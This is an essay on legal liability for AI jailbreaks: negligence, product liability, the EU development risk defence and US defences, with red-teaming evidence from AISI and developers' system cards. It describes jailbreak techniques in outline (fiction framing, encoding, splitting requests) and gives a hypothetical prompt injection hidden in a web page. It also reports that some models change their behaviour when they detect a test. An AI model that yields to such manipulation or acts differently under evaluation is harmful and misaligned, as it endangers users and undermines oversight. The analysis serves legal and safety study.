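# Can AI developers avoid liability by arguing that jailbreaks were undiscoverable?

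## What a jailbreak is and what the developer would have to argue

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. A model that can help with chemistry homework can usually also explain how to make a poisonous gas. Developers therefore add safeguards by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and banning some users. People get around these safeguards by presenting a request as fiction, writing it in code, or splitting it into pieces that each look harmless. If someone is then harmed and sues, the developer may argue that nobody could have found the weakness in advance. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of legal claim and on exactly what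 the developer means, because people use much the same words for at least three different arguments.

Two other failures are easy to confuse with a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a web page or an email, and the text redirects an AI system that somebody else is using. The user has done nothing wrong and may never notice. A safeguard can also fail without any manipulation, as when a chatbot answers a plain question that its developer meant it to refuse. These differences matter in court because the developer can blame the user for a jailbreak and the outsider for a prompt injection, but has nobody else to blame when a safeguard fails without manipulation.

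The internet lawyer Jess Miers expressed the intuition on the developer's side when she told the magazine Reason that "it's hard to justify holding companies liable when they've implemented reasonable safeguards" and a user deliberately gets round them. A court would have to examine both conditions, whether the safeguards were reasonable and whether the user acted deliberately. Neither condition concerns whether anyone could have discovered the weakness.

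### What the injured person has to prove

An injured person can usually try two kinds of claim. One is negligence, where the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and so caused the harm. Because the court judges the developer's conduct, a developer that tested thoroughly and fixed what it found has a substantial argument. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025. One reason, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), was that OpenAI's extensive work on reducing such errors showed an absence of negligence. A developer facing a jailbreak claim would want to make the same argument about its testing.

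In theory, strict product liability removes that defence, because the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how American courts developed this rule in the mid-twentieth century for mass-produced goods that left the factory with a flaw. The standard example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack, which lawyers call a manufacturing defect. Because every copy of a model shares the same jailbreak weakness, it is better classed as a design defect, meaning that the product's design is itself unacceptably dangerous. It may also fall under failure to warn, which covers dangers that users would not see for themselves.

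American courts have returned to something like negligence for design defects, even though these claims are still called "strict" liability. The older consumer expectations test treats a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most courts now use some version of the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose "Restatements" summarise the law without binding anyone, proposed that claimants must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version of the product. Sharkey notes that few courts have fully adopted that requirement. Still, once a court compares designs and their costs, what the developer knew and could have built becomes relevant again.

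The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, sets a single test for defectiveness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a European Law Institute paper by a group of law professors, examines how these rules apply to chatbots. Death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm count as damage, as does some damage to property and data, but ordinary distress and purely financial loss do not. The paper identifies causation as a particular hurdle where software output "only prompted a human to take a decision" that led to the harm. Most jailbreak cases fit this description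 because someone has to follow the chatbot's instructions before they cause harm.

### One invented case

Suppose a company begins selling a consumer chatbot by subscription in 2027. The chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. Before release, the company tried every published jailbreak method against it and fixed the weaknesses it found. A user then gets past the refusal with a method that no researcher had described, and the chatbot supplies the instructions.

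The user may then try the instructions at home and breathe in the gas, or may release the gas in a shared stairwell and injure a neighbour who has never used the chatbot. A third case involves no jailbreak. The user asks the chatbot to summarise a web page of cleaning tips, where an outsider has hidden a command of a type nobody had seen work before. The chatbot follows the command and advises mixing two products to remove a stubborn stain. The user trusts the answer, mixes them and ends up in hospital.

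In each version, the company knew the general risk, that jailbreaks and prompt injections happen to every chatbot. It did not know the method (the kind of trick that worked), and certainly not the single prompt (the exact words). Almost every developer will have a defence that requires only ignorance of the single prompt, but almost none will have one that fails if the developer knew the general risk.

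### Three arguments that sound alike

A developer who argues that a danger was undiscoverable is making a claim about the state of knowledge. In Europe, the development risk defence excuses a maker if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. In the United States, the claim that the danger was unknowable when the product went on sale is one half of what lawyers call the state-of-the-art argument. In a negligence claim, the developer needs no special doctrine to make this argument, because reasonable care cannot include precautions against something nobody could know about.

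The argument that a use was unforeseeable, by contrast, is about what people do with the product. The company may have understood its chatbot well and still not have expected anyone to use it this way. Under the doctrine of foreseeable misuse, a maker is answerable for wrong uses it should have designed for. Superseding cause can relieve a maker of liability when someone else's later act, often a crime, is the real cause of the harm. If the injured person misused the product, comparative fault may reduce the compensation. In negligence, foreseeability also helps determine whether the developer owed a duty at all.

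OpenAI has made this argument in court. A woman sued it over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. In a motion that Law360 reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), the company replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That argument concerns one man's intentions, so a developer could make it just as well if its safeguards had a well-known flaw.

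The hypothetical company is in a weaker position on this point than it may think. It trained its chatbot to refuse this very request, which is fairly good evidence that it expected people to ask. It did not foresee the method, but whether that matters legally is a separate dispute.

The developer's remaining argument is that, although everyone knew chatbots can be jailbroken, nobody knew how to build a useful one that could not be. In American law, this falls under the risk-utility test and the question of whether a reasonable alternative design existed. The term "state of the art" covers both "we could not have known" and "we could not have fixed it", which probably adds a lot of confusion to the discussion. The European defence covers only the first. The European Law Institute thinks a court applying the 2024 Directive may be able to find a defect without asking whether a better version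 was possible. However, it cautions that software errors are to a large extent unavoidable, so the public may not be entitled to expect their absence.

A lawyer can plead all of these arguments in the alternative, but evidence for one can undermine another. A developer can use records of many failed attempts to stop jailbreaks to show that no better design existed, but the claimant can use the same records to show that the developer's engineers knew about the problem.

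### Is a chatbot a product?

The product liability doctrines apply only if the chatbot is a product. Sharkey traces the line between products and services to courts' reluctance to impose strict liability on doctors, architects and other professionals, who sell judgment and should be liable only when that judgment is poor. Software does not fit neatly into either category. Courts have also refused to treat ideas and words as products, so the publisher of a violent game is not strictly liable for acts the game inspires.

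The leading American decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III had spent months talking to role-playing characters on the Character.AI app. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, moments after an exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service.

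In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of the claims. It distinguished complaints about what the characters had said about sex and suicide from complaints about how the app was built: it did not check ages, it gave users no way to report problems or screen out indecent content, and its characters imitated human mannerisms. The court treated the app as a product for claims based on design flaws, but not for claims based on "ideas or expressions" that users encountered in it. The harm had come through conversations, which the mother said the app's design had made possible.

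The court's treatment of negligence may matter just as much, because a negligence claim can proceed even if a chatbot is a service. Under Florida law, a duty arises when someone creates a generalised and foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it, and the court found that the complaint met this standard. Because the standard concerns the general risk, a developer in Florida would have difficulty denying any duty on the ground that it had never seen a particular jailbreak method.

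Nobody in *Garcia* alleged that the boy had jailbroken the app, so applying the case's distinction to the invented company is guesswork, but the claim could fit it. The neighbour in the stairwell would complain about the safeguards rather than the existence of the instructions, arguing that the refusal was too easy to bypass, that no second filter checked the answer, and that nobody was watching the account.

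Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That seems overstated for an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters say. His objection is stronger against a jailbreak claim, because a refusal is a decision about which words come out, and it is hard to call a refusal defective without looking at the words.

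The decision also has limits as a precedent. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the mother's allegations as true. It later declined to allow an early appeal on the question, and the parties settled before any ruling on the merits, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) records. The court also allowed the claim that Google had supplied a component of the app and could be liable as its manufacturer. Goldman reads this as a threat to anyone who lets outside firms build on a language model.

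Developers still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots, though their arguments as defendants don't settle the question. California has grouped a number of suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) take that title as a sign that judges are willing to consider the theory. The title is weak evidence, and OpenAI's own filings in those cases call ChatGPT a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, that label would be decisive if a court accepted it. It would decide only the strict liability claims, however. In May 2026 Google argued in a suit over another suicide that the changing output of chatbots is not a proper subject for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*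 (2026). OpenAI made much the same argument to a Florida federal court in three suits over the university shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

In the best-known verdict of 2026, a Los Angeles jury in March found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. But the California court managing those cases had held in 2023 that social media platforms are *not* products for product liability purposes, and had let the negligence claims go ahead, as McWaters and Stubblefield note. The verdict therefore shows that a claim about design can succeed even when the platform is not legally a product, but it is little evidence of whether chatbots are products. American law is also unsettled on whether other software is a product. The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product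 Behavior* (2026), points out that the same gambling app was a product in one state and not in another.

Europe starts from firmer ground, because the 2024 Directive names software as a product and its preamble includes AI systems and software supplied over the internet. Services as such remain outside. To tell the two apart, the European Law Institute proposes to ask who is really using the software, the customer or the provider, and offers four criteria:

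- who decides to use this software for the purpose, instead of some other means;
- who determines when, how often and in what circumstances it runs;
- who enters the prompts, commands or other data;
- who is primarily responsible for overseeing and assessing the output.

A person driving their own car does all the equivalent things, while a taxi passenger leaves them to the driver. By these criteria, a subscriber typing into a chatbot is like the person driving their own car. The institute says that a companion chatbot which urges a lonely user towards suicide is a product, and the invented chatbot would be a product too. The prompt injection makes the third criterion less clear, since part of the input came from an outsider, but the user still chose the tool, started it and was the first to see the answer. Where a business runs a model to serve its own customers, the business may be providing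 a service, but the developer has still supplied the business with a product.

The Directive's preamble also excludes mere information, and a developer might argue that instructions for making gas are mere information. The institute would distinguish information that a system displays unchanged from information that it generates or selects through its own functions. An answer composed after a jailbreak belongs in the second category. The classification is less clear if a hijacked chatbot repeats the outsider's text word for word, although obeying the hidden command is arguably a malfunction in itself. The institute admits that all of this is provisional until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules.

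### Two American defences that come first

In the United States, a developer may be able to get the case dismissed before anyone argues about defects. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It still protects services well when outsiders supply the harmful material. In September 2026, a federal judge in California relied on it to dismiss a suit over fraudulent apps in Google's store, with permission to amend, as reported in Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

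Section 230 is a poor fit for chatbots because they write their own answers, and Quinn Emanuel found that parties have litigated most of the early chatbot cases without it. Recent decisions involving Meta also suggest that the fit is poor. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts have become more reluctant to dismiss cases early when claimants allege that a company's AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content. A jailbreak gives the developer a slightly better argument, because the user worked hard to produce the output. Goldman has suggested, in a paper quoted by Reason, that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. Section 230 is most likely to apply to a prompt injection, particularly if the chatbot merely passed on what the outsider had written.

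The First Amendment's protection of speech is the broader threat to these claims. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The think tank AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* finds extensive case law supporting that argument. The Florida court accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. It doubted that a human makes an expressive choice when a language model generates text. Goldman calls this plainly wrong because speech is words strung together.

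The California judge who reviewed the social media verdict used an approach that does not depend on that question. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge separated liability for content from liability for product design under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. If that approach holds, the wording of the complaint will matter a lot.

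In a jailbreak claim, the developer can hardly present the output as its own message, because it had tried to stop its chatbot from producing that output. The argument that liability would infringe users' right to receive information is harder to dismiss. The free speech organisation FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection, litigants could force developers to remove ideas the litigants dislike. A damages award for a weak refusal does not order anyone to remove an idea, but a company that has paid one will probably make its chatbot refuse more questions, including some from people with good reasons for asking.

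## What developers can know about jailbreaks before release

If a claim survives those early defences, undiscoverability becomes a question of fact about what the company could have known on the day it released the chatbot. The answer depends on how a court describes what the company allegedly could not have discovered.

If a court asks only about the general risk of jailbreaks, or only about the single prompt used, its choice of question largely determines the answer. The factual dispute is about methods, which work on a model or similar models regardless of a prompt's exact wording. Some methods are in published papers, some would take a competent tester an afternoon to work out, and some might take a team months.

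Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works on many different forbidden requests without a redesign, and narrow if it unlocks only one task or a few. Most published tests look mainly for universal jailbreaks. In an early example, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked outside testers to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in thousands of hours, but a jailbreak that got nine answers would not have counted as a success. Because a single answer could be enough to injure someone, a failure to find a universal jailbreak tells a court less than it might seem to.

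### How long experts take

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the developer's policies forbid. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

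The work needed to jailbreak a model varied widely. The institute tested two models released six months apart on requests about biological misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public, and it worked on 98% of requests. Jailbreaking the later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked on 89%.

If the ten-minute weakness was public before that model's release, the developer could have looked it up. The seven-hour attack was not public, but it took roughly one working day of expert time, so a company that employs such experts would struggle to call it undiscoverable. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, which matters for estimating how many people could misuse the model but much less for judging what its developer could have found.

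Other comparisons in the same work are also awkward for developers. On one model, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours to find, while one for another kind of harmful request took ten minutes. For the same category of request, the time needed differed about tenfold between two recent models from different companies. Jailbreaking models that anyone can download and run took around 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, a failure that a developer can find just by making the request.

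The institute found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks. Across models, scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort the company had put into its defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) likewise attributed the gains to engineering investment. A developer therefore can't easily argue that the strength of its safeguards was outside its control or simply reflected the technology's age.

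The hypothetical company had tried every published method, so it had not missed a known jailbreak that takes ten minutes. But its chatbot's refusal concerned cleaning products, and companies tend to reserve their strongest defences for subjects such as biological weapons. The unpublished method it missed could well have taken closer to ten minutes to find than seven hours.

These times are rough because they come from people who break AI systems for a living, and because the tests measure whether the model complied, not whether a beginner could have used the answer. In 2026, the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

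### What developers concede in writing

A developer's own publications can help prove that it knew the general risk of jailbreaks. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic assumed that attackers would probably need jailbreaks and planned its defences accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the safety document that accompanied the model, states that the company did not expect its cybersecurity filters to be perfectly robust. It did expect them to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", meaning specialists hired to attack the system.

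That is a developer's own pre-release estimate of how discoverable a method would be. It would count against the company if a claimant's jailbreak took an amateur one evening to find, but would help the company if it took a skilled team several months.

Anthropic based its confidence on a set of tests, most of which asked attackers to make the model complete realistic hacking tasks. The main results were these:

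| Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two narrow ones, on simpler tasks |
| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long tasks |
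| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier approach | One serious task and several simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks, against 73% and 57% on two older models |

A lawyer who tells a court that 100,000 attempts failed should expect to be asked who made them. The public competition's hundred thousand attempts produced two minor successes, while a handful of specialists at the institute made progress in an afternoon. The competitors' handicaps, which Anthropic lists, explain part of the difference. They could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and they were attacking similar safeguards on an older model. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time its specialists took did not show how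 Fable 5 compared with other systems.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the US government had learned of a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing the model's safeguards, and it restricted access to the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. It added that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually, and that it suspected no provider could achieve perfect resistance.

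Anthropic rated the Amazon finding as minor because weaker models could spot the same software flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had trained a new filter that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more innocent requests. Even by the company's account, an outside team had found a gap that weeks of testing had either missed or left open. The episode is decent evidence that competent people can discover methods that are unknown to the developer at release, using what is available at that time, though it does little to show that anyone could have extracted something dangerous.

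OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also says it is "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist" for any model of this type, and that the company aims to make finding them require substantial resources. One part of OpenAI's automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single high-end AI chip. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, neither of which users can see. They found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then took steps to block. Four outside firms were told which layer of defence had stopped their attacks, but found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

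The same document compares generations on a fixed set of hostile prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of those in a high-risk biology category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. On cybersecurity prompts, the rates were 91.5% and 59%. The comparison overstates the improvement because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat the older models. The test also left out the extra filters that protect the product, so it understates how hard the product is to jailbreak. The share of prompt injection attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a real improvement, but about two in every thousand attacks still succeeded, which is a lot for a chatbot that reads web pages all day.

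A developer that has published such statements cannot plausibly deny knowing the general risk. A smaller company that has published nothing is in much the same position, because it could have read what its competitors and the institute wrote.

A more graded measure of discoverability would help for methods, and Anthropic has drafted one with industry partners as part of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A technique gets the top score for discoverability if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted person who reported it is keeping it confidential. A court could use a similar measure but would have to drop the confidentiality criterion, because the scale rates how easily an attacker could obtain a technique. A confidential technique may still have been easy for the developer to find.

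### Why nobody can test every input

Testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs to a model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> different sequences of 100 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, and people can also spread a request over a long conversation.

A developer can infer quite a lot from a sample of jailbreak attempts about those it has not seen. Suppose each attempt has a small chance *p* of working. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in 100 attempts, about 63% in 10,000, and almost 100% in 100,000. OpenAI scores one of its tests in a similar way, passing the model only if it resists every attempt in a series.

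Developers can also estimate the success rate from failed attempts. If all *n* attempts fail, the highest plausible success rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. All 2,000 attempts in Anthropic's private competition failed, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, another 100,000 attempts would produce about 150 successes. This estimate is rough because it assumes that attempts are independent and that future attackers are no better than past ones, but real attackers learn from their failures and share what they learn.

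A developer can know that some jailbreak will work without knowing which one, just as an insurer knows that some of the houses it covers will burn down. The developer can truthfully say that it could not have tested a particular prompt, but it could say the same of practically every prompt, including those that use a technique it had known about for years.

Test results also may not carry over to real use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). The report's summary adds that reliable testing before release has become harder (reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2026). A developer can fairly cite this to explain why it missed something, but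 it can't also rely on clean test results as if the problem did not exist.

### The best case for the developer

A developer's claim that it could not have known about a jailbreak deserves to be taken seriously in some circumstances, such as when the attack is of a new kind. Suppose the developer's specialists had searched for months with inside access, outside firms and a government institute had also searched, and all of them had missed a method that a research group found only after a long project. The developer could also present evidence that its safeguards had generally held up against unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI tests for this by keeping some of its automated attackers out of training, and GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against those attackers as well. With that record, the developer arguably could not have found the method on any reasonable budget.

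The claimant would answer that novelty depends on how the method is described, since a method that is new in its details can nearly always be described more loosely as a variation on an older one. Expert witnesses could argue about this for a long time. Engineers can help by testing whether modest changes to the defences against older, related methods would have stopped the new one.

The other circumstance is an ability that nobody had measured. Developers build many safeguards for particular dangers, so if nobody realises that a model can do some harmful thing, there may be no filter for it. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. It concluded that current tests may understate what models can do. Someone who builds better tools after release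 could bring out an ability that the developer had looked for and not found. The International AI Safety Report also describes new abilities as unpredictable, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Evidence of new abilities can also emerge quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes how a few days of tests on the still unreleased Astra led the company to conclude that it could not rule out abilities in its most dangerous category. A developer that cannot rule out an ability knows that the model may have it. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A developer's argument that it had not measured an ability is therefore strongest where nobody had a reason to test for it. The argument would not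 help the invented company, which had trained its chatbot to refuse the request that led to the harm.

Both arguments depend on how hard the developer looked. Sunayana Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict what AI systems will do, and that whether anyone can foresee a harm depends largely on the diligence of the system's creators. Rane proposes presuming that AI behaviour is unpredictable and letting developers rebut this with published analyses of how the model behaves and independent tests across the real range of uses. The extent of testing matters even if courts do not adopt that presumption, because a company that ran few tests will have found few jailbreak methods and may be genuinely unaware of others at release. An injured person will usually need the company's internal test records to tell whether it missed a method because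 it tested too little or despite a serious search.

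## The European development risk defence

The current version of the European Union's development risk defence is Article 11(1)(e) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the 2024 Directive. A company is not liable for a defective product if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defectiveness. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, a serious search for jailbreaks does not by itself excuse a developer. It matters only as evidence of how hard the weakness was to find.

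The defence began as a political compromise. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces it to the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused malformations in thousands of babies. A 1976 draft directive would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that science could not detect at the time, but the European Parliament wanted an exemption. The 1985 Directive included the exemption but let each member state remove it.

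Companies have rarely won with the development risk defence. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied the defence for the European Commission in the early 2000s, found its use "still rather limited". The employers' federation BusinessEurope, which wanted to keep the defence, conceded that companies had seldom invoked it and had succeeded even less often. This record dates from before the law clearly covered software.

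### What the developer has to prove

The injured person first has to show that the chatbot was defective. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely may be enough for the court to presume one, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. A developer therefore needs Article 11(1)(e) only if it has failed to persuade the court that its safeguards were good enough.

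The developer then has to prove that nothing known anywhere in the world would have allowed the weakness to be discovered. A neighbouring defence requires proof only that it is "probable" that the defect arose after the product went on sale, but Article 11(1)(e) does not include that word. National law sets the standard of proof, so the difference in wording may matter little in practice. Even so, a developer that leaves the court unsure whether the weakness was discoverable should lose.

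The 2024 Directive also gives claimants a way to get the developer's test records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the Directive's preamble, this includes documents the developer has to compile for the purpose. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The developer will often want to produce these records anyway, because they are its best evidence that the jailbreak was hard to find.

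The Commission's 2022 draft reserved the defence for manufacturers, but the final text extends it to importers and other companies in the supply chain. An injured European can sue these companies when the developer is based outside the EU, for example in California.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading authority is still the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), which interpreted the 1985 version of the defence. The Court held that the standard is scientific and technical knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than the safety practices of the producer's industry. What the producer actually knew is irrelevant, because the law presumes that it was informed. The Court limited this standard to knowledge that was accessible when the product went into circulation, a condition it found implicit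 in the text.

Recital 52, a numbered paragraph in the preamble to the 2024 Directive, repeats this test almost word for word. Under the test, the invented company would not have a defence merely because it had tried every published jailbreak, even if no competitor had done more. A start-up with five employees would face the same standard as OpenAI.

The Court left it to national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, had argued that a producer should know about a study that an American university publishes in an international English-language journal. In his view, the same might not be true of a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region.

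That example is out of date. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq points out that anyone can find a Chinese journal online and translate it within seconds, so a producer can no longer realistically plead lack of access. According to the commentary, a newer difficulty is the volume of material. A search for research on measles and encephalitis produced a few hundred papers in 2000 and produces tens of thousands today, many of them unreliable.

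Claimed jailbreaks present a similar sorting problem, since they may appear in a paper, a forum post or a video, and may not work. But a drug company needs a long study to check whether a reported side effect is real, while an AI company can often check a reported jailbreak by typing it in, so overlooking one is harder to excuse. It is arguable whether a trick shared in an obscure chat group counts as "scientific and technical knowledge". A court could reasonably say that a working technique is technical knowledge whoever wrote it down, and then ask how anyone outside the group would have found it.

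### A rival's unpublished findings

Suppose a competitor's testers had found the method before the invented company released its chatbot, and had told nobody. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) reports that Mr Justice Burton considered a similar point in an English case about infected blood. He took the Manchurian example to mean unpublished research kept within one company's laboratory, which would not be accessible. He did not have to decide whether knowledge must be accessible, because both sides agreed that it must, and an English trial judge does not bind courts elsewhere. His reading is still sensible, because a company cannot consult research that a rival is hiding.

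The rival's finding could still undermine the defence, which fails if accessible knowledge would have allowed someone to discover the defect, whether or not anyone had published it. If the rival's testers found the method in two days using published techniques, their success is good evidence that others could have found it too. That evidence may be difficult to obtain, because the 2024 Directive's disclosure rules cover the parties to the case, and national law decides what a court can demand from a competitor.

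Findings shared in confidence are harder to classify. A government institute may tell a developer about a jailbreak without publishing it, or several companies may exchange reports under a secrecy agreement. The knowledge is plainly accessible to the companies that receive it, but not to a small firm outside the arrangement. The Court's objective test suggests the same answer for every company, yet it would be strange to hold the small firm responsible for reports it had no way to read. It would be even stranger to let a developer rely on the defence when its own staff had found the method and kept it secret. Recital 52 excludes the company's "actual knowledge" from the test, but the exclusion is meant to stop companies from pleading ignorance, so a court would probably treat what a company knew as accessible to that company.

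### What exactly must be undiscoverable

The defence requires that nobody could have discovered the defectiveness, meaning the lack of safety that the public is entitled to expect. A developer cannot rely on it merely because it could not have foreseen the specific accident, such as a particular user releasing gas in a particular stairwell, or because it knew about the weakness but had no way to fix it.

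A developer would like to describe the defect as narrowly as possible, because if the defect were the chatbot's response to one exact prompt, the defence would excuse almost every jailbreak. This description also seems wrong in ordinary language. The user's prompt exposed a weakness that the chatbot already had.

The claimant would describe the defect broadly, as the fact that people can talk the chatbot out of its refusals. On that description the defence fails, since the company knew of the general risk and had tested for it. Burton took a similar approach to the infected blood, where producers knew of the risk but had no way to tell which bags were infected. The developer could fairly reply that everybody knows software contains errors, so if such general knowledge were enough, no software maker could ever use the defence. The 2024 Directive covers software and keeps the defence, so the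 legislators presumably expected it to apply to some software. However, knowing that chatbots will give dangerous instructions to people who get round their refusals is much more specific than knowing that programs have bugs, and a court could hold that this knowledge defeats the defence without abolishing the defence for all software.

If the court focuses on methods instead, the dispute is about how hard this method was to find. Article 11(1)(e) contains no limit on cost or effort. Read literally, it would count a method as discoverable if a thousand experts could have found it in ten years using the techniques of the day. That can't be quite right, because random typing would eventually find every jailbreak, so every jailbreak would count as discoverable. A workable test would be whether competent testers, using the best techniques accessible at the time, had a realistic prospect of finding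 the method. The expert times in the previous section, from ten minutes to seven hours, would clearly meet that test.

Experts could try to recreate the search by giving fresh testers the original version of the chatbot and only the literature that existed then. The test would be imperfect because testers who know that a jailbreak exists will look harder than those who don't. Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that it is difficult to judge whether a producer did enough to check that nobody knew more, because the court has to reconstruct a past state of knowledge.

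The defence makes a difference mainly for a jailbreak that was very hard to discover but is easy to use. For example, a research team might spend a year finding a method that anybody can then copy in a minute. If a jailbreak takes only modest effort to find, the chatbot is more likely to be defective, but the same effort would also have revealed the defect, which weakens the defence. If finding it takes months of specialist work, the developer has a good defence but may not need it, because a court could decide that the public isn't entitled to expect protection against such an attack.

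### The sale date or the period of control

For a jailbreak of that kind, the outcome may depend on which date the court uses to assess the state of knowledge. Article 11(1)(e) refers to the time when the product went on the market or into service "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A hosted chatbot runs on the company's own servers, so it stays within the company's control until the company shuts it down or hands it over.

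In a variation on the invented case, the company releases its chatbot in March 2027, when nobody could realistically have found the jailbreak method. Researchers publish the method in June. In September a user copies it, and the neighbour is hurt.

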